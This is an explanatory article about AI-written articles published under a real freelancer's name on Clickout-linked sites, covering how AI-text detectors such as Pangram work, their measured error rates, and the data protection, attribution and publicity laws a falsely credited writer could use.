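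Touati was also less able to do anything about it than the reporters at McClatchy. Their names appeared on versions of their own reporting, usually with an AI label, and they could often read the text first. As unionized employees, they could refuse together. Touati was a freelancer who no longer had access to the system, and by his account none of the reporting was his. He had declined to write with AI while he worked there, but that applied only to the articles he submitted, so after he left someone else could put his name on AI-written text.

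Unlike Minihane, Touati knew whom to complain to. The operators of the Daily Tidings used a false owner to hide their identities, and Saslow's lawyers advised that even a search for them might fail. Touati had a contract with Clickout, which had a registered company in Britain and an address where he could send a formal claim.

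## How to tell whether AI wrote an article

Touati could only infer from what he saw on the pages that AI had written the five articles of May 2026. When Waugh says AI wrote an article on a Clickout site, he usually cites a score from Pangram, an AI-text detector made by a Brooklyn company of the same name.

### How a text detector works

Pangram analyzes only the words of a text, without any information about how they were produced. Version 3.1, released in January 2026, needs at least 75 words. According to Pangram (2026), it splits the text into sections called windows and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

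*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trained an early version of its detection program. It started with about 28 million texts written by people in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, including 500,000 news articles. For each text in a smaller initial training set, the company had a language model write a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length, so the program had to tell the two apart by style. The company then ran the program on more of the human texts, added some that it had wrongly flagged as AI to the training set, along with new AI-written counterparts, and trained it again. In the company's own test, this cut the share of human news articles wrongly flagged from 0.55 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

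Some differences in style are easy to count. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited texts as in human ones, though it also found that AI-edited text is much harder to recognise than text AI wrote from scratch. But Pangram does not work from a list of suspicious words, and nobody can fully explain why it flags a particular article.

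Pangram's percentage is the share of a text that appears to contain AI writing, according to the company's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026). When Waugh reports that an article came up as 100 per cent AI-generated, he means that Pangram flagged all of its text, not that AI certainly wrote it. Pangram also gives a confidence level, but the company warns that this is "not a calibrated probability estimate", as quoted in *Pangram 4 review*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI.

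The label "fully AI-generated" doesn't rule out human work. According to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*, it also covers text that AI generated first, so an editor may have revised it. No detector can show who put a byline on an article or whether a person edited it before publication.

### Portraits

Waugh checks authors' portraits with Identifai, a separate service for images. Image detectors generally work like Pangram. Developers train them on real photographs and generated pictures until the detectors can tell the two apart by their patterns. Websites routinely shrink or compress portraits, which can blur those patterns.

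Waugh reported in February that Identifai had rated the portraits of two new gaming writers, Brian Merrygold and Callum Mercer, as AI-generated. In June it gave the same result for the portraits of Isabella Torres of She Kicks, Steve Adams of Football Blog and Matthew Bancroft of Sportscasting. Waugh gives no error rate for Identifai, but he also found that the last three had almost no online presence beyond their author pages. A generated portrait is evidence about the author's identity but not about who or what wrote the articles.

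Press Gazette now has an interest in both detectors, Pangram and Identifai. In September 2026 it launched Made by Humans, a checking tool for publishers that includes them (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Waugh had published most of his scores by then, but the launch is a good reason to rely on tests by people with no stake in the tool.

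### What the tests found

The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) made the most thorough comparison of commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four AI models write matching ones. They ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free one. They also put the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanising" program.

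| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, by model | "Humanised" AI news missed, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 1–4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4–7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 35–57% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 57–95% |

The first two columns of results use a cut-off at the midpoint of each detector's scale. RoBERTa missed few AI texts at that cut-off only because it flagged nearly every text as AI. Pangram did best overall, but the AI models in the test are now old, and Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated.

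More recently, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2 on text from 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced human-written abstracts of scientific papers to key points, then expanded the points again. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it classified as fully human 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, Meta's newest model in the test. Age alone did not explain the differences, since Pangram easily detected text from some of the later models. The company withdrew this version at the end of September. It had already needed to update the detector once that year because, as it acknowledged, the detector was classifying some text by new OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

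Its successor has done better, at least on text that AI wrote from scratch. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 per cent of fully AI-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. Pangram's own figure for Pangram 4 is 99.66 per cent, with one false alarm in about 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

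The evidence on humanised text conflicts. Pangram caught at least 96 per cent of the humanised news in Jabarian and Imas's test, but in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught less than 4 per cent of AI-written academic text put through a commercial humaniser. The two tests used different texts and were done at different times, and a humaniser that fails against one version of a detector may work against the next. Clickout showed its staff a video on humanising AI text, so its articles could be harder to catch than those in most tests.

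In the same study, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64 per cent after AI had lightly polished them. An honest writer who has a chatbot tidy up a draft can therefore get a result that suggests AI wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise found very few false alarms for Pangram's "AI" label on essays from before ChatGPT, but many more when "mixed" results counted as AI. Most of the scores Waugh reports for Clickout's sites are 100 per cent, which makes light polishing a less likely explanation.

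None of these tests used casino guides. Such pages often describe one operator after another in nearly the same words, and repetition is a known weakness of AI detectors. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist used AI text that rhymed or repeated itself, and Pangram labelled 86 per cent of 588 samples as human. The samples were deliberately difficult, and the journalist was still fairly impressed with Pangram.

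The casino pages under Touati's name are in German, which raises another difficulty. Emi and Spero reported accuracy above 99 per cent for German product reviews and Wikipedia articles, but gave no figure for German news. Judging by a translation test in the newspaper study described next, Pangram would be more likely to miss the pages if somebody wrote them in English with AI and then translated them.

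### AI in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of them, a little over half as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Weather had the highest share of any subject.

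The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 news outlets they sampled, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Even newspapers with no connection to gambling or parasite SEO therefore seldom told American readers when they used AI.

Some of the researchers work at Pangram, so the company had a part in a study that relied on its own product. They checked it against GPTZero, which agreed on 98 per cent of a sample that Pangram had labelled human but only 78 per cent of one it had labelled AI-generated. They attribute some of the disagreement to how the two programs treat mixed texts. False alarms can hardly explain the main result, because at the 0.08 per cent rate that Jabarian and Imas found for news, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 150 articles, and it flagged about 17,000. Even so, Russell and colleagues decline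 to say for certain how any particular article was written.

### Why the same flag means more on some sites

A detector's flag is more reliable when machine-written articles are more common at the article's source. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-written ones. It will flag 475 of the 500 machine-written articles and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so one flag in six will be wrong.

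If *p* is the machine-written share of all articles, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human articles it wrongly flags, then the machine-written share of flagged articles is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). On a site where 80 per cent of articles are machine-written, 99.7 per cent of the articles the same detector flagged would be machine-written, because there are few human articles to flag by mistake.

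The table also uses the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. GPT-5 was the easiest model to detect, and Muse-Glimmer was the hardest.

| Machine-written share | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flagged articles that are machine-written | Unflagged articles that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 95% | 1% | 99.7% | 17% |
| 5% | 93.5% (GPT-5) | 0.02% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
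| 5% | 20% (Muse-Glimmer) | 0.02% | 98% | 4% |
| 80% | 93.5% (GPT-5) | 0.02% | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| 80% | 20% (Muse-Glimmer) | 0.02% | Over 99.9% | 76% |

Because the detector raises so few false alarms, a flag is strong evidence of AI writing on either kind of site. A "human" result is much weaker evidence of human writing. On the site in the last row, AI wrote three quarters of the articles that the detector labels "human".

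The rate of 0.02 per cent comes from a single mistake in 5,000 texts, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11 per cent. That would lower the 98 per cent in the fourth row to about 91 per cent. The calculation also assumes that errors on different articles are independent. Pangram may falsely flag many articles by the same person if their style resembles AI writing, so ten flags on one writer's work are weaker evidence than one flag on each of ten writers.

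### Evidence besides the score

The best evidence of how an article was produced is in records that only the site's operator has. A revision history records dates and accounts, and can show whether a text was written over several hours or appeared all at once. Text that appears all at once may come from a chatbot, but many people write in a word processor and paste in the finished article. Server logs record when a request reached the site and from which internet address, and often whether it came from a browser or an automated program. They could help to show who or what published the five articles at dawn, though many companies delete such logs after a few weeks or months. Clickout's own colour-coded labels for AI use would be more direct evidence than either, if whoever applied them did so honestly.

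Outsiders have to work from the published page. They cannot tell from leftover tags and links how much of a text a chatbot contributed, so a detector score is better evidence about the text as a whole.

Invented quotes are also a sign of AI writing, because language models produce them so readily. Jabarian and Imas, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the topic of a real news story about a failed bill in North Dakota and asked for an original passage. The model's version quotes a Senator Maria Rodriguez and a Senator James Mitchell, neither of whom is in the real story. Human reporters have made up quotes too, so a false quote is stronger evidence that an article is unreliable than that AI wrote it.

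A reader's impression of the style can be useful evidence of whether AI wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks recognise AI text accurately. Touati used AI for research but not for writing, so it is unclear whether he has the same skill.

The number of articles a writer publishes is weak evidence of AI use unless it is extreme. Torres, Adams and Bancroft each published several articles a day, but Warnock-Estrada wrote about six a day at GamesHub without any suggestion that AI wrote them. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that a digital marketing expert who appeared to be making heavy use of AI published more than 50 a day. That many articles is good evidence of automation, but it does not show that the author is fictitious. Publication times are even weaker evidence,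 since anyone can schedule an article.

Some evidence concerns only the author. A portrait with "ChatGPT" in its file name probably came from ChatGPT. Reporters can also ask a publisher to confirm that a writer exists. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) reports that none of the publications Waugh asked could verify four writers on finance and cryptocurrency, and that two removed the writers' articles. Such evidence is a sound reason to distrust a byline, but it doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote the article.

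### How well the claims about Clickout hold up

The most general claim, that Clickout uses AI to produce articles, is the best supported. The company has said so, and screenshots of its labels are consistent with this.

Among individual articles, the evidence of AI authorship is strongest for Sportscasting's piece about Declan Rice. The text provides two separate kinds of evidence, since Pangram flagged all of it and it contains quotes that are missing from the interview it was based on. Merrygold's articles on Videogamer come next. Pangram flagged them too, and the evidence that their author is invented is very strong, but most of that evidence concerns the author and not the writing. She Kicks's report on the cup final is certainly wrong, and its out-of-date names are typical of a language model, but Waugh gives no detector score for it, so AI authorship is probable but less well supported.

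The articles by the "ESI Editorial Team" also scored 100 per cent. Abu-Fadel, who relays the scores, does not say how many articles Press Gazette tested. The byline's description does not state outright that software writes the articles.

The public evidence is weaker for the five articles published under Touati's name in May, because it consists of his own reading of their style, tags and timing. Anyone could easily add to it by running the archived copies that Übermedien linked to through a detector, if they are long enough. Since Clickout was already using AI widely by then, a result of "AI" would make his conclusion close to certain, while a result of "human" would do little to refute it.

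The claim that AI wrote the 28 casino pages has the least support, because nobody has published a detector score or any other direct evidence of how they were written. Touati can object to having his name on them whether or not AI wrote them.

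## What the law offers a writer whose name is used without consent

Touati's only reported legal step is the data protection claim he sent Clickout on 2 June 2026. Waugh mentions no lawsuit or complaint to a regulator, and nobody has reported a ruling on the claim. The claim got Touati's name off five articles, but by the middle of July 28 casino pages had his byline.

### Why a byline is personal data

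The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. A name alone may not identify someone if several people share it, but Touati had written for these sites for two years, so anyone who knew his work would take the byline to mean him. "By Ben Touati" is therefore information about him, whether it is true or false. Britain kept a very similar law, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

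A company needs a legal ground for using personal data. While Touati worked at Clickout, his contract or the company's legitimate interest in crediting its writers would have been enough. That interest may still justify leaving his name on articles he wrote, but a company would probably have no legitimate interest in crediting him with articles he didn't write.

The data must also be accurate. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Case Studies Accuracy* that companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can demand correction, and also erasure if the company had no right to use the data. Removing the name from a falsely bylined page achieves both. The company normally has a month to respond, but its duty to be accurate does not depend on a complaint, so Touati should not have to find and object to each new page.

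He can also ask the company for a copy of the data it holds about him and ask where the data came from. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a man could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees. Touati could make a similar request about his author account. The answer might show when somebody attached his name to the casino pages, if the system recorded it.

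A writer can claim compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. The court held in another 2023 case that a claimant must show some harm as well as a breach of the law, but that the harm need not be serious. Awards can be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of some data in a leak. Touati, who told Waugh that he felt "exploited", could argue that his harm was greater because readers might believe he recommended the casinos.

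He could also ask Google to stop showing the pages in searches for his name. Under a 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice, a search engine must do this if the person provides enough evidence that a significant part of the content is manifestly inaccurate. That case was about statements in articles, and a court might treat a byline differently. He could make the request without knowing who ran the site, but the pages would still come up in searches for casinos.

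### Whether casino pages count as journalism

Article 85 of the GDPR (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*) requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to provide exemptions for journalism. Without these exemptions, a politician could demand that a newspaper erase an unwelcome story. They differ between countries, and a publisher generally gets those of the country whose law governs it.

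*Apply the journalism exemption*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out four conditions a publisher must meet to be exempt from a data protection rule. The publisher must use the data for journalism and intend to publish journalistic material. It must also reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that obeying the rule would be incompatible with its journalistic purpose.

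The ICO interprets journalism broadly and says the exemption is likely to cover everything in a newspaper or magazine except paid-for advertising. An honest comparison of casinos might therefore qualify even if it earned commission, since consumer reviews are an established kind of journalism. The case for exemption is much weaker if nobody tried the casinos and the page exists mainly to send gamblers to them. The ICO suggests considering, among other factors, the purpose of the publication and whether the publisher tried to check its accuracy.

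A European ruling also makes it harder to treat every commercial publication as journalism. A Swedish company ran a database called Lexbase, where people could pay to look up criminal convictions. A man convicted in 2011 wanted his data erased and, according to Lindahl's *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application*, sued for 300,000 kronor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026) that merely putting criminal convictions online for payment is not, in principle, journalism. PPC Land adds that no EU country can use its own constitution to remove the GDPR's remedies. Casino guides are free to read and contain written recommendations, so the ruling does not settle whether they are journalism.

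Touati may not need to prove that the casino pages aren't journalism. Even if they were, Clickout would have to explain why it could not publish them under the right name or no name. The ICO gives editors some freedom in how they present material, and an editor might have a good reason to protect a writer with a pen name, but that would not justify using the name of a real person who did not write the article. The same reasoning applies to the five gaming articles, which look much more like journalism.

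### Which company is responsible, and which regulator would act

The data controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and that may not be the website's owner. Clickout denies owning Esports Insider, but it would still be a controller if it decided whose names went on the pages. If it made those decisions jointly with the site's owner, Touati could use his rights against either of them, and a court could order either to pay the full compensation.

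A claim must also be brought against a legal entity, and Clickout is a trading name. Finixio, the British company behind it when Touati signed his contract, reportedly parted with all its staff at the end of 2024, so another company may have made the decisions in 2026. Websites that collect data about their readers must name the data controller in a privacy notice, so the notice is a sensible place to look for the company's name. It wouldn't be proof, because a different company might control the data about authors.

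The answer determines which law and regulator apply:

| Where the controller is | Law | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with no EU office involved | UK GDPR, and perhaps the EU GDPR | The ICO, and perhaps Sweden's IMY |
| Malta | EU GDPR | Malta's IDPC, with IMY taking part |
| Britain and Malta, deciding jointly | Both | The ICO and the IDPC |

The first row is uncertain because of how the EU GDPR treats companies outside the EU. It applies to them when they use data about people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services. The German pages offered casino recommendations to readers in the EU, but the data were about Touati, who was not the customer. He could argue that his byline helped to sell the service to other people in the EU. A company could reply that the rule protects only the people who are offered the goods or services.

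Touati does not need to settle any of this before he complains. He can complain to the ICO, and to IMY because he lives in Sweden. If the controller's main EU office is in Malta, the Maltese regulator would normally lead the EU case. None of the published reports mentions an investigation by any of these regulators. He could get compensation only through a court or a settlement, and the EU GDPR lets him sue in Sweden. A Swedish judgment would be fairly easy to enforce in Malta but harder in Britain, which has left the EU's system for recognising judgments.

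### Rights in a name and in authorship

Three other laws concern false credit or the use of a name more directly. They differ in what Touati would have to prove:

| Law | What the writer must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UK copyright act of 1988, section 84 | Somebody presented him as the author of a work he did not write and, for a web page, knew or had reason to believe that this was false | Damages and a court order to stop |
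| German Civil Code, section 12 | Somebody used his name without permission and harmed his legitimate interests | Removal, and an order against repetition if more violations are likely |
| Swedish act of 1978 on names and pictures in advertising | A business used his name in marketing without his consent | Reasonable payment for the use, and further damages if the business was at least negligent |

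In Britain, section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to him as author, which matches Touati's complaint almost exactly. The work doesn't have to be protected by copyright, whereas a real author's right to a credit applies only to a copyright work. A publisher therefore can't easily avoid the claim by arguing that nobody owns copyright in AI text, though it might still argue that a machine's output is not a literary work.

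Printed copies with a false credit infringe the right even if the publisher had no reason to doubt the credit. But publishing on a website is a communication to the public, which infringes the right only if the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the credit was false. Clickout might say that the five May articles resulted from a software error. But after Touati complained on 2 June, anyone at Clickout who put his name on another article had good reason to check.

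The politician Alan Clark won a case under section 84 in 1998, after the Evening Standard printed parodies of his diaries. The newspaper had named the real author, but the judge found that many readers would still think Clark had written them. Touati's byline is a simpler case, since the pages presented him as the author with no hint of parody. His difficulty would be showing that the British right applies, because it covers publication in Britain and a court might decide that German pages about German casino offers were not aimed at readers there.

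Section 12 of the German Civil Code can apply when people would wrongly connect a named person with a product, though courts do not treat every mention of a name as a use of it. A byline on a casino recommendation arguably makes that connection. Touati could also rely on the general right of personality, which German courts have developed to protect people from false quotations, among other things. When a magazine printed an invented interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, the courts awarded her 15,000 marks, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award in 1973.

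Such a claim may not work against a Maltese company in Germany, although that would be the natural place to bring it. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a person who wants content removed from the internet must go to a court that can deal with all of the harm. For Touati, this would probably be a court in Sweden, where he lives, or in Malta. A German court could award damages only for the harm in Germany.

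The Swedish act covers advertising, not ordinary journalism, so it is of little use against the May articles. It fits the casino pages much better, if a court accepts that an affiliate's recommendations are marketing. Touati would have to show that a business used his name to promote a product without his consent, but not that the text was false or that AI wrote it. A court would then set a reasonable payment, perhaps based on what such a use would normally cost. If the business acted intentionally or negligently, he could also claim for distress, and a criminal court could fine the person responsible. But he would first have to persuade the court that Swedish law applied, because the pages were in German and perhaps came from Malta or Britain.

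### What a freelance contract may permit

Freelance contracts often transfer copyright in the articles to the publisher and let it edit, translate or republish them. A publisher with these rights could change an old article heavily and still argue for keeping the original byline. This could matter if the casino pages were based on something Touati wrote, though in his October statement to Press Gazette he denied writing any of them.

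Some contracts also let the publisher use the writer's name and picture to promote its websites. A court would probably read such a clause as covering only the writer's own work. A broader clause could expressly allow the company to put the name on other people's texts. Under the British act, a writer can consent to this or sign a waiver of the right against false attribution. Consent would also defeat a claim under the Swedish act. Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and a false byline remains inaccurate whatever the contract says.

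Nobody has published Touati's contract or reported which country's law governs it. A freelance writer could ask for a clause that limits the use of their name to articles they have approved and requires the publisher to close their author account when the work ends. McClatchy's reporters won some similar protection through their unions, but a freelance writer usually has to negotiate alone.

### Rules that protect readers

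The EU's AI Act mainly addresses whether readers know they are reading AI text. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but not this one.

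The rule makes a large exception for text that a person has reviewed or that has gone through editorial control, provided a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Clickout has said it combines AI with "human checks and edits". If it does so for every article and accepts editorial responsibility, it may publish AI text in the EU without a label. The errors on its football sites are a reason to ask for evidence of those checks.

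The Act does not require the responsible person's name to appear on the article, so a publisher can qualify for the exception even if the byline is false. The journalist Alberto Puliafito has written about a fictional reporter, Aria Bloom, whose publisher eventually relabelled her an AI research agent. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a complaint that regulators have not yet worked out who is responsible for such a reporter's news.

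Touati would get little from Article 50(4). The five May articles and all the reported updates to the casino pages date from before August, though the rule might cover pages the site has published since. A list of the best baccarat casinos also probably doesn't count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but they go to the state, and the Act gives a falsely named author no right to compensation.

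Rules on disguised advertising may be more relevant to the casino pages. EU law and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 both ban editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that a business paid for the promotion. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted payment to include any benefit with economic value, as long as it is connected to the publication, so a casino's commission would probably count.

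A prominent notice that the site earns commission would solve most of that problem, but it would not correct other misleading statements. If "im Test" makes readers think that somebody tried the casinos, and nobody did, the phrase could break the general rules against misleading consumers, even on a page labelled as advertising.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body, can order a company to change or withdraw an advertisement but cannot fine it. German law lets competitors and consumer associations sue, so a rival affiliate might have the right and a financial reason to challenge the German pages. Touati would have trouble using these laws because they protect customers and competitors, and he was neither.

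### The Grammarly lawsuit

An American court may soon have to consider how far a company can use writers' names to sell the output of an AI system. In August 2025 the writing tool Grammarly added a feature called Expert Review to its $12-a-month subscription. The feature produced editing suggestions under the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. Angwin learned about it from an article by the journalist Casey Newton, and on 11 March 2026 she sued Grammarly's owner in New York.

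According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), users first saw that Grammarly was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". A comment such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared under her name beside the text, and clicking on it opened a longer suggestion that Grammarly described as "inspired" by her. Her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*, describes a suggestion to add an invented passage about a patient whose private medical details went to Facebook. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her as saying that following such advice could end a journalist's career.

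Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Grammarly used in this way without consent, a group she believes includes at least several hundred people. Three of her four claims rest on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that this differs from copyright, which is about copying someone's work. The fourth claim is that Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. New York law requires a company to get written consent before using a living person's name for advertising or trade, and a jury can award extra damages if the company knowingly used the name without that consent.

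Superhuman has withdrawn the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised for how the company introduced it but called the legal claims baseless and said the company had only credited its sources, according to the aggregator Particle News. The case is before Judge John Koeltl. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists only a news item about the filing, and no ruling appears to have been reported.

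Grammarly's defence would be harder to apply to Touati's byline. A suggestion "inspired by" Angwin leaves room to argue that she did not write it, but a byline presents the named person as the author. New York's courts protect the use of names in connection with news. In *Finger v. Omni*, a 1990 case that Angwin's complaint cites, the state's highest court sided with a magazine that had illustrated an article on fertility with a photograph of a large family. But that protection does not extend to an advertisement disguised as an article, and a court might well decide that a casino guide written to earn commission is one.

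Touati could not easily use the New York law, because it covers the use of a name within the state and the casino pages were for German readers. Europe has no single equivalent, so he would have to choose among national laws that each fit only part of his case. Angwin also had the advantage of knowing from the start which company to sue.
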